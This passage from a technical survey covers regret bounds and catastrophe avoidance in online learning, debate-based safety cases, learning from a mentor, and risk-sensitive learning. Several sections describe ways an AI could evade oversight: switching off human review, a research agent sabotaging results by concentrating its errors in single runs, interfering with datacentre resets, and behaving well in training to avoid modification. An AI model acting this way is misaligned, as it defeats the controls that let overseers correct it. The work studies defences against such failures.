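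A bigger difficulty is that the derivation assumes the engineers can calculate U_t exactly. Christiano grants that they can't, because which decision was best may depend on facts that produce no feedback for years. He therefore aims only to do as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, rather than on every possible sequence.

He also thinks poor feedback can let low-stakes decisions add up to a disaster. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what an AI system is doing, the situation can still get worse one step at a time. Suppose every decision does 0.01 units of harm that the training signal misses. Retraining can't correct that harm, so after T decisions it reaches 0.01T, however small ρ is.

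Christiano had already described a harder problem in a 2018 discussion, in which the inputs change and the model fails by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it. The filter, for example, could allow an action that switches off the human review. The engineers would then get no more labels and couldn't retrain the filter, and ℓ would no longer be a constant. Because a single wrong decision can cause this, the setting was never low-stakes, even if every earlier decision was harmless.

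Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, are working on this other half of the problem. They plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) outlines one that relies on the low-stakes assumption. Its example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

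People may not be able to judge such an agent's work directly, so the training signal comes from a debate between two AI systems. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system, the prover, supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The debate narrows to a point simple enough for a model of human judgement to decide, and both systems receive rewards based on that decision.

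The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies, so that neither could gain much by changing its own.
2. With these strategies, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, its error rate doesn't drift above a slightly higher level ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

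The low-stakes assumption becomes necessary once the agent is deployed. To keep the error rate below ε, the company puts every answer and action through a debate and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This works only if the company can tolerate the errors the agent makes before each retraining. The final claim depends even more directly on low stakes, since it allows for some errors to remain.

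Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the argument as a regret bound. With ℓ for the retraining delay, it is

O(ρℓ√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's. The second covers the errors that remain even after successful debate training, and it grows linearly with T. With ρ = 1, ℓ = 1,000, ε′ = 0.1% and constants of 1, the terms are equal at T = 10¹². For larger T, the second term dominates, and the lost share of the total value approaches 0.1%. The errors that remain after debate training correspond to the best rule's errors in m = M* + regret.

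#### How small ε′ can be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves the kind of theorem this argument needs. If the debated claims don't depend too heavily on a small set of evidence, and the prover makes only claims whose answers it knows, then the prover gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5δ, where δ is an error parameter in the theorem. An ε′ of 0.1% would thus require δ = 0.02%. If the systems can't find arguments that meet both conditions, the prover's expected reward falls below a known threshold, so developers can tell that training hasn't succeeded.

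The theorem applies after training has succeeded, but a judge who sometimes errs can make learning much harder. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. In one example, the correct answer is the same for every question. Two cooperating debaters each pick one of two arguments, and one of the four combinations leads even a reliable judge to the wrong verdict. The debaters don't know which one, and it can change from question to question. With a reliable judge, they can still learn the answer after fewer than nine mistakes on average.

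Suppose the judge now also gives the wrong verdict in a randomly chosen third of the rounds, whatever the debaters do. The verdict is right with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so the debaters can learn nothing from it. Over 3k such rounds, the judge fails in k of them on average and the debaters make 1.5k mistakes.

The effect can be much larger for other classes. If debaters with a reliable judge can be made to err D times, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to kD. In ordinary online learning, M* has a coefficient of 1, so a learner's error rate approaches that of the best rule. Lechner and colleagues conclude that in debate, the debaters' error rate may never approach the judge's. With D = 20, a judge who is wrong 0.1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong about 2% of the time, up to a constant factor.

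Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Lechner and colleagues' worst-case theorem doesn't refute this, especially since they prove it for debaters who cooperate. But it means that a low error rate for the judge isn't enough to establish a low ε′.

#### How many errors sabotage takes

To argue that the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome, Buhl and colleagues estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions it would need to sabotage a paper. Because they can't tell which errors the training signal will miss, they treat each one as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it. They then compare Z with the number of bad actions they expect in one run.

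Suppose Z is 30 and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run with ε = 0.1%, so it takes ten bad actions per run on average. If these occur independently, only about one run in four million has 30 or more. But the average would be the same if the agent took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. A saboteur would have good reason to concentrate its errors like this. The company therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which an average over many runs doesn't provide.

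It also has to stop bad actions from adding up across runs, since the expected total reaches 30 after three runs. This is one reason for resetting the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute asks how developers can ensure that the errors left after training don't have correlations or structure that would subvert human intent.

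### Where the stakes are high

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, and they write that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If a few errors can be disastrous, a low error rate no longer rules out an unacceptable outcome. Online training fails too, because it corrects the agent only after it has acted. A model that behaved well during training to avoid being changed could do its damage the first time it behaved differently.

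The first of their two suggestions for such cases is to apply the debate and retraining to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The agent could generate many candidates, and the company could use the checks to reduce the remaining errors. They think this might be enough to keep the error rate low in deployment, but would only partly address the harm from the errors that get through. How much it helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. If each check misses one bad action in ten, three independent checks together miss one in a thousand, while three checks that all miss the same actions still miss one in ten.

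Their second suggestion is to get more out of methods the safety case already needs. For example, developers need a way to detect whether a model is avoiding certain strategies during training so that they won't be reinforced. If developers could do this by finding situations in which the model would behave differently, they could also train it on those situations before deployment. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that human judges make fewer errors when more is at stake, in which case most of the remaining mistakes would be harmless. They say they are far from confident in any of this.

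They still see a use for the low-stakes argument as it stands. A company might be able to run an early, very capable system under conditions careful enough to count as low-stakes, and have it do alignment research that could help make later systems safe.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this kind of research is low-stakes. The four authors, three of whom also wrote the safety case sketch, argue that later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but that in alignment a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Reviewers may also miss it, because training an AI system on human approval leaves the errors that people are least likely to notice.

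Errors in different papers can also be correlated. If ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they can all be wrong one time in ten.

Bowkis and colleagues still consider online learning promising for maintaining performance when inputs change. The difficulty is that the company acts on the results. An agent in a sealed datacentre can do little harm directly, but the company may release a dangerous system because it believed a wrong paper from the agent.

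## The view that irreversible errors call for a different measure

Outside the low-stakes setting, one error can destroy the value of every later decision. Suppose that in round 100 of a million, the company's filter allows the assistant to delete the customer database and every backup, and the company closes. The assistant keeps proposing actions on the abandoned machines, but they no longer matter. Allowing and blocking them incur the same loss, so no rule in the class does better than the filter in any of the remaining 999,900 rounds. If the filter made no other mistake, its regret is at most 1, or a millionth per round.

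The company has fallen into a *trap*, a state that nobody can leave and that offers little or no value. The fall adds little to the filter's regret, because regret compares the filter with other rules only on the inputs that actually occurred. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes this as defining regret relative to prior errors. Under such a definition, a learner succeeds if it does as well as possible from its current state, even if another policy (a rule for choosing actions) would have led it to a much better one.

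### Heaven or Hell

Their example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the agent receives a high reward, say 1, in every later round. The other leads to Hell, where it receives 0 in every later round whatever it does. The agent cannot know beforehand which action is which. Once it is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so any action it takes is also the best available, and its regret relative to prior errors stays at zero.

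The obvious fix is to compare the agent's reward with what the best policy would have received from the start. An agent in Hell then falls behind by 1 in every round, so its regret after T rounds is about T. This measure reflects the catastrophe, but no agent can guarantee low regret under it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows why with two environments. One action leads to Heaven in the first environment and Hell in the second, and the other action does the reverse. An agent that takes the first action with probability q has expected regret (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second, so its expected regret is at least T/2 in one of them.

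A Bayesian agent faces the same difficulty. It starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and its Bayesian regret is its expected regret averaged over those environments. Kosoy points out that a prior containing traps is usually unlearnable, meaning that no algorithm can make Bayesian regret per round tend to zero. If the agent is 99% sure that the first action leads to Heaven, it can do no better than take that action, and its Bayesian regret is still 0.01T.

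Some priors with traps are still learnable. For example, if the company can first run a doubtful command on a copy of the database, the filter can learn whether the command is destructive without risking the original. The hard cases are actions whose consequences show up only when someone takes them for real. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a big open question how an agent should act when its environment may contain such traps.

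### Agents that try everything

Strong asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret from the start, but it is dangerous too. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 in each round and never start over. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled so that the maximum is 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between its value and the best value still available tends to zero with probability 1. Because only the value still available counts, an agent in a trap meets this standard.

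The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, that no course of action has a value that approaches 1, so the agent can never settle into nearly perfect rewards forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or eventually lose every recognizable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. The word suits an autopilot that can no longer reach any state in which it crashes, because it has lost most of what an autopilot can normally do. It wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself.

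The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives maximal rewards forever after one more try.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too. By the No Heaven assumption, its present rewards fall short of the maximum, so it can't keep passing up the chance.
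4. It therefore tries everything infinitely often, including whatever might destroy it. If each such attempt has at least a 1% chance of doing so, the agent survives 1,000 attempts with probability at most 0.00004, and it can't survive them all.

Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose gap tends to zero only on average, provided the opportunity for destruction keeps arising in a fixed share of rounds.

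The argument depends mostly on the demand for optimality in every computable environment. There is no reason for a filter with 1,024 rules to allow for a world in which deleting the database a fifth time brings permanently high reward. A designer can also drop the demand. AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable environments by a prior and maximizes expected reward, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In one of the paper's simplified examples, the agent can safely get a reward of ½ per round or try an alternative that might begin to yield 1 at some unknown time. After the alternative fails in round 100, the probability that it will ever yield 1 is down to 1/103, and trying again isn't worth the lost reward.

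Such an agent may never discover a better option, and Cohen and colleagues find that reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

### Multiplying instead of adding

In the last step of that proof, the probabilities of surviving each attempt are multiplied together. Supporters of a different measure want to judge learners this way throughout. Let p_t be the probability of a catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds is then the *survival product*,

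S_T = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_T).

This holds even if the rounds aren't independent, because each p_t already takes the earlier rounds into account. Since 1 − x never exceeds e^(−x),

S_T ≤ exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)).

If the sum of the catastrophe probabilities grows without limit, the chance of survival therefore falls to zero. If the sum is finite and no single p_t equals 1, the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever. After some round, the remaining probabilities add up to less than ½. A product of terms 1 − p_t is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the p_t's, so the agent survives all those later rounds with probability at least ½. The earlier rounds are finite in number and each leaves some chance of survival, so the agent also has a positive chance of reaching the later ones.

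It isn't enough for the probabilities to fall towards zero. They must fall fast enough, as a comparison between 0.1/t and 0.1/t² shows.

| Rounds (T) | Sum if p_t = 0.1/t | Survival | Sum if p_t = 0.1/t² | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 47% | 0.16 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.44 | 24% | 0.16 | 84% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.13 | 12% | 0.16 | 84% |

If the chance of a fatal error in round t is 0.1/t, the learner's chance of survival halves each time the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. If it is 0.1/t², the learner survives forever with a probability of about 84%. Replacing 0.1 with another constant c changes the figures but not the pattern, because over T rounds the sum of c/t grows like c ln T, while the sum of c/t² stays below 1.65c. Both sums are sublinear, and with c = 0.1 both averages are below three in a billion after a billion rounds. A guarantee that only makes the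 average tend to zero therefore doesn't distinguish a learner that will probably survive from one that is almost certain to fail eventually.

The usual √T rate is much worse than either. If p_t = 1/(2√t), the p_t sum to about 99 over 10,000 rounds, so the chance of survival is below e^(−99).

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask for help, which is how it can bring its catastrophe probabilities down this quickly without trying the dangerous actions. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or queries a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI or a human driver in a robotic vehicle. When it queries the mentor, it sees the mentor's action, and that action is carried out. In the company's case, the mentor would be a reviewer who decides on a proposed action before the assistant carries it out, rather than afterwards.

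The agent's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and its goal is to maximize the product of these payoffs. It never observes a payoff, since people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret measures how far its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's, and the aim is *subconstant regret*, a total that tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The agent must also become self-sufficient, which means that its number of queries must grow more slowly than T. Without this requirement, it could ask the mentor in every round and have no regret.

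The sum of catastrophe probabilities can't go down as rounds pass, but it can be smaller for a larger T. The agent knows T in advance, and it is more careful from the beginning when it expects a longer run.

The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to cases it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*. Write μ_t(x, y) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y on input x, and m(x) for the mentor's action. Then for some constant L,

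|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Doing what the mentor would do in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, treating a 3.1 mm spot the way the mentor treated a 3 mm spot changes the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.001.

This approach depends on how distance is measured. Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting one that doesn't may look almost identical as commands, so a suitable measure has to put them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it must be able to look up the distance to the nearest earlier case. Plaut and colleagues call this task far from trivial and leave open whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure the right kind of distance.

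The model also treats the mentor as a fixed function of the agent's input, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reviewer who uses information the filter lacks.

#### Why a mentor isn't enough

Even with a perfect mentor and local generalization, the problem can be hopeless. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm makes at most Q queries in expectation, its worst-case regret is at least of order

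L√(T/(Q + 1)).

This grows without limit whenever Q is sublinear. So an agent that asks its mentor questions less and less often can cause a catastrophe with probability approaching 1, even if the mentor never causes one.

The opponent in the proof does damage through many small risks. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L = 1, T is 100 million and the agent makes 10,000 queries. The opponent divides the interval into a million equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe there. Local generalization limits how dangerous the other action can be. The two actions are equally safe at the edges of a section, and the other action's probability of causing a catastrophe averages 1 in 4 million.

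An answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest, so the agent has to guess in at least 99% of them. About half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes roughly 50 million small risks. Their probabilities add up to about 12.4, so the agent has about a 4 in a million chance of surviving.

The number of sections is a compromise. With 100 million, each wrong guess would carry so little risk that the risks would total only about 0.125, while 10,000 would be few enough for the agent to ask about every one.

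#### The algorithm

The opponent can flip the right answer from section to section only because the mentor's policy may be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension d is enough. A finite *VC dimension* (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way) is also enough if the opponent can't concentrate its choices on a few inputs. Real-valued spending limits have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1.

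The algorithm combines ordinary online learning with requests for help:

1. Before the first round, make a finite list of policies that represents the whole class, and give each policy a weight of 1.
2. In each round, query the mentor with a small probability p. After such a query, lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
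4. Among the recorded cases in which the mentor chose this same action, find the one nearest to the current input. If it is farther away than a set radius r, query the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of Hedge, a close relative of randomized weighted majority. This version updates only in rounds when the agent asks the mentor, and it keeps disagreements with the mentor rare. Step 4 lets the agent act alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case, so an error can add at most Lr to the risk.

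Let n be the number of dimensions that describe an input. With the right choice of r and p, the bound on the number of errors is of order dT^(1/(2n+1)) log T, and each adds at most LT^(−2/(2n+1)). The product gives a total regret of order

dL · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

which tends to zero. Some constants depend on the mentor and on how freely the opponent can choose inputs. With n = 1 and a billion rounds, leaving out d, L and the logarithm, the bound allows about 1,000 errors with a risk of one in a million each. Over a longer run it allows more errors, but the risk of each one falls faster than their number grows. So subconstant regret doesn't require the agent to stop making errors.

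Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to know T if it uses the standard doubling trick, running the algorithm for a block of rounds, then for a block twice as long, and so on. Eventually each block's regret bound is smaller than the previous block's by a nearly constant factor, so the bounds have a finite sum. Making the first block longer reduces that sum. An agent that runs forever can therefore satisfy the finite-sum condition relative to its mentor.

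For spending limits, a different algorithm works even without the restriction on the opponent. It divides the line of possible inputs into small intervals, queries the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half when too many inputs fall into it. The opponent who bisects can still force errors forever, but they occur ever closer to a payment that the mentor has already judged, and local generalization makes such errors nearly harmless. This assumes that a payment just above the limit is only slightly more dangerous than one just below it, and whether that is true depends on why the company set the limit.

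#### How long the guarantee takes

The rates get much worse as n increases. The share of rounds with a random query can be calculated exactly as p = T^(−1/(4n+2)), but the regret figures below omit all constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Random queries at T = 10⁹ | Regret factor T^(−1/(2n+1)) ln T at T = 10⁹ | T at which random queries fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 13% | 0.33 | 10¹⁰ |
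| 5 | 39% | 3.2 | 10²² |
| 10 | 61% | 7.7 | 10⁴² |

At a million actions a day, a filter with two-dimensional inputs takes 27 years to reduce the reviewer's random checks to one action in ten. With ten dimensions, the reviewer still sees most actions after a billion rounds, and the regret bound is too large to be informative. Describing an email or a piece of code probably takes more than ten numbers.

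The algorithm also requires too much computation to run. With d = 7 and a billion rounds, the list of policies may have about 10⁶⁰ entries, and the algorithm has to go through it in every round. Plaut and colleagues are optimistic that known techniques will yield an efficient version. The theorem shows that learning safely from a mentor is possible in principle, but it isn't yet a design for a filter.

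### When the mentor isn't perfect

For the question of how errors accumulate, the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to the class is the crucial one. It makes the sequence of mentor answers realizable, so there is no M* term for disagreements with the mentor. But the mentor's own risk remains. Because regret here is a difference of logarithms,

−ln(agent's survival) = −ln(mentor's survival) + regret.

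This has the same form as m = M* + regret. The regret term now vanishes instead of growing like √T, but the comparator's term can still grow linearly.

Suppose the mentor is safe with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶ in every round. Over 10⁷ rounds, the mentor's survival probability is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷) ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005.

An agent that matches this mentor perfectly has zero regret but almost no chance of surviving ten million actions. At a million actions a day, the company reaches that total in ten days.

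Plaut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that high-stakes applications should employ a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, perhaps people should avoid the application altogether. Formally, they want the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe to stay close to 1 in every round. The mentor in the example already meets that description. For a 99% chance of surviving 10⁷ rounds, the risk per round has to be about 10⁻⁹, and for 10⁹ rounds it has to be 10⁻¹¹. How safe the mentor must be depends on T, and for an agent that runs forever, no constant risk above zero is low enough. (The mentor's policy stays fixed in the model, but the environment may change, so the mentor's risk can have a finite sum if the world itself becomes safer quickly enough.)

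Per decision, the company would have faced almost the same risk with human reviewers alone, but the agent lets it make far more decisions. The filter handles 10⁷ actions in ten days, which would take a reviewer who handles 1,000 a day 27 years.

#### Regret on the product or on its logarithm

The version of the paper published in 2025 defines regret using the logarithm of the survival product. Plaut and colleagues explain in a footnote that subtracting the agent's survival probability from the mentor's would be less strict. With the mentor above, that difference can never exceed 0.00005, so an agent that destroys everything in the first round would have nearly the same regret as one that matches the mentor exactly.

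When regret is measured with logarithms, the destructive agent has infinite regret. An agent that takes twice the mentor's risk in every round has a regret of about 10, while an agent with a regret of 0.01 has 99% of the mentor's chance of survival. The comparison is therefore meaningful even when the mentor is poor. But the mentor is no safer under this measure, and an agent that nearly matches its 0.00005 chance of survival will almost certainly not survive either.

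If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the two definitions agree much more closely. An expected regret of 0.01 on the logarithm then guarantees a survival probability of at least e^(−0.01), or about 99%.

### Environments with traps

The company wants more than survival, since a filter that blocks everything might keep the database intact and still be useless. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also have to earn rewards. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave, nobody resets the agent, and the number of states may be infinite.

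Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the agent enters Hell in round 100 of a million and the mentor reaches Heaven, the agent's regret is almost a million. Under standard learning assumptions and local generalization, Plaut and colleagues obtain sublinear regret with a sublinear number of queries. They believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states when some errors are irreversible.

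The last step didn't require a new algorithm, because any algorithm that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward here. Roughly, an agent that has to be safe whatever the dangers are must follow its mentor closely, which also earns it the mentor's rewards. In a particular environment, though, staying out of traps is usually not enough to do well.

Because this regret counts rewards lost along the agent's own path, even a sublinear bound now gives some protection against traps. Suppose the mentor earns 1 per round and the agent falls into a trap with probability q during the first half of the run. Its regret is then at least qT/2, so q must tend to zero as T grows for the regret to be sublinear. The bound gives less protection against a trap near the end. In a run of a million rounds, an agent that destroys the database 1,000 rounds before the finish loses at most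 1,000 in reward, which a bound of order √T can allow. The regret also leaves out losses after round T, when the company will presumably still be operating.

The bound on regret per round also shrinks slowly. In n dimensions, the bound on total regret over T rounds grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the bound on regret per round falls to 10% of the maximum only after 10²² rounds.

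In 2019, Kosoy had found a way to avoid unlearnable traps under stronger conditions, with finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually do better than the mentor. The rule doesn't help if no state ever recurs.

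Cohen and colleagues also leave exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. But they measure its performance from the situation it has reached, so a trapped agent can meet this guarantee too. Mentee's safety depends on the mentor not leading it into traps while the mentor explores.

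### Unlimited losses without a mentor

A company that deploys many copies of an assistant may not have a mentor to review each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. In each round, the agent either abstains and receives a reward of exactly 0, or commits to an existing policy and receives a reward that is at most 1 but could be an enormous loss. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward can change by at most L per unit of distance as inputs become less familiar. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

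Caution is provably necessary. Suppose an input lies at distance 2 with probability ½, at distance 4 with probability ¼, at distance 8 with probability ⅛, and so on. Every input is at a finite distance, but each possibility contributes 1 to the average, so the average distance is infinite. If committing at distance x earns 1 − Lx, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard algorithms for such problems are exposed to this because they start by trying every action at least once.

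But caution can't always keep regret low. Suppose L = 1 and every input in a million rounds is at distance one million. Committing either earns 1 every time or loses 999,999 every time, and the agent can't tell which without committing. It may miss a million in rewards if it never commits, and it may lose almost as much if it commits even once. If the two possibilities are equally likely, either choice has an expected regret of about half a million, so Liaw and Plaut conclude that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when all inputs are this unfamiliar.

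For independent inputs from one fixed distribution, they do find an algorithm with sublinear regret. It abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar input and commits inside the region unless the evidence shows that committing is harmful. The region grows with the length of the run, T, because a longer run allows larger losses. Sublinear regret is a looser standard than a finite sum of catastrophe probabilities, since it permits bad mistakes as long as the total loss remains small compared with T.

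The approach also needs an action that is always safe. For the filter, that action would presumably be blocking, but blocking an urgent security update can leave the company open to an attack that destroys the same database.

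## The view that catastrophes can be built into the loss or the comparator

The company could keep using regret instead of the survival product, and set the loss to a large number C for a catastrophe and 1 for any other error.

This can change which rule is best. Suppose rule A errs on 1% of actions but never catastrophically. Rule B errs on 0.1%, but one in a thousand of its errors is a catastrophe. Rule B's loss per action is then 0.001 × (0.999 + 0.001C).

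| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | A's cost per action | B's cost per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.001 |

A becomes the better rule once C exceeds about 9,000. At a million actions a day, A makes 10,000 mistakes a day, all repairable, while B makes 1,000, about one of which does permanent damage. With C = 10⁶, a no-regret learner's average loss approaches 0.01 or less, so in the long run it causes at most one catastrophe per 100 million actions, compared with about 100 for B.

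### The price of a large C

Regret bounds scale with the range of the losses. If losses lie between 0 and C, the familiar bound becomes C√(½T ln N), so regret per round is at most

C√(ln N / 2T).

At a million actions a day, with 1,000 rules and C = 1, this falls below 0.001 after about 3.5 million actions, or three and a half days. With C = 10⁶, it takes 10¹² times as many actions, or about 9.5 billion years. Even then, an excess loss of 0.001 per action could mean one extra catastrophe in every billion actions.

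The bound that depends on the best rule's own losses is much better here. The argument about the total weight also works for losses between 0 and 1, and rescaling it gives a regret of at most

√(2C·L* ln N) + C ln N,

where L* is the best rule's total cost. If A is the best rule, then L* = 0.01T, and the bound on regret per round reaches 0.001 after about 1.5 × 10¹¹ actions, or 415 years. The last term alone is worth about seven catastrophes. A company that closes after its first one can't afford to learn this way.

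No algorithm can remove the factor C in the worst case. An opponent can make every error catastrophic. The problem is then the ordinary one with all losses multiplied by C, so the lower bound of √(dT/8) is also multiplied by C.

The right value of C is also unclear when a catastrophe ends the company. If a catastrophe near the start destroys the value of all remaining rounds, C is roughly T, and the usual bound on regret per round grows like √T instead of shrinking.

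### Penalizing volatility

The company could also penalize rules whose losses vary more. At C = 1,000, B still has the lower average loss, but its rare catastrophes give its losses a standard deviation of about 1, compared with 0.1 for A. If the company adds the standard deviation to the average loss, A scores 0.11 and B scores 1.0, so the company would choose A.

Investors use similar measures to balance returns against risk. *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman, 2006) studies two of them: the average return minus its standard deviation, and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation. The paper proves that under either measure, no online learner can guarantee that its regret tends to zero, even with only two options.

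The proof for the first measure uses 2n rounds. Option 1 pays 0 or 2 at random in each of the first n rounds and exactly 1 in each later round. Option 2 always pays ¼. The learner can divide its stake between them. If 0 and 2 occur equally often in the random rounds, the two options score as follows.

| Average minus standard deviation | After n rounds | After 2n rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 |
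| Option 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Option 2 is better at the first checkpoint and option 1 at the second. If a learner starts with option 2 and then switches, its payments jump from ¼ to 1, which counts as volatility. Its final score is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, about 0.04 short of option 1. Holding some of option 1 from the start would raise the final score but lower the score at the first checkpoint. Whatever fixed share of option 1 the learner holds in the first half, it falls short of the better option by at least about 0.011 at one of the two checkpoints, however large n is.

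Under ordinary regret, a learner that switches to a better option immediately earns the same as that option. Under a risk-adjusted measure such as the Sharpe ratio, its earlier rewards still affect its score, which Even-Dar and colleagues describe as a switching cost. For the Sharpe ratio, even a learner that knows the whole sequence in advance can't match the best option at every checkpoint.

A related limit applies when rewards are independent and random instead of chosen by an opponent. Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2018), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, penalize the variance in each round. For any fixed distribution of rewards, regret can grow as slowly as log T, but in the worst case over distributions it is proportional to T. A learner that hasn't yet identified the better option bases its choices on random past observations, and the resulting variation counts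 as risk. *Order Optimal Regret Bounds for Sharpe Ratio Optimization under Thompson Sampling* (2025) covers the Sharpe ratio, where the learner must estimate variances as well as averages.

These theorems are about volatility, which is a rough stand-in for catastrophe. Standard deviation also penalizes unusually good outcomes. Conditional value at risk, the average cost in, say, the worst 1% of cases, is closer to what the company cares about. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) develops online algorithms for that measure, but evaluates them by the ratio of their cost to the best possible cost rather than by regret.

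Even-Dar and colleagues do find a version of their problem with vanishing regret. It penalizes each reward only for differing from the average over a recent window, whose length has to grow more slowly than √T. This suits a trader who worries about short-term swings, but it works poorly for the company because the deletion of the database would stop counting once the window had moved past it.

### Capping the loss

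In 2016, the AI safety researchers Ryan Carey and Jessica Taylor found conditions under which the cost of a catastrophe drops out of the regret bound. They use a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options and can find out only about the option it chose. Each round goes like this:

1. The learner sets a probability for each option. An opponent sees these probabilities and gives every option a reward R between 0 and 1 and a risk q of catastrophe.
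2. The learner draws an option, then decides at random whether to explore or deploy.
3. If it explores, it observes R and q but receives no payoff and causes no harm. If it deploys, it receives the payoff R − q/τ but observes nothing.

The *risk tolerance* τ might be as small as 10⁻²⁰, so 1/τ corresponds to C. For the company, exploring could mean having a reviewer examine the proposed action without anyone carrying it out, much like querying a mentor.

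With payoffs as low as −10²⁰, a standard bandit algorithm has a useless regret bound. Carey and Taylor therefore train the learner on a capped payoff,

R − min(q/τ, z),

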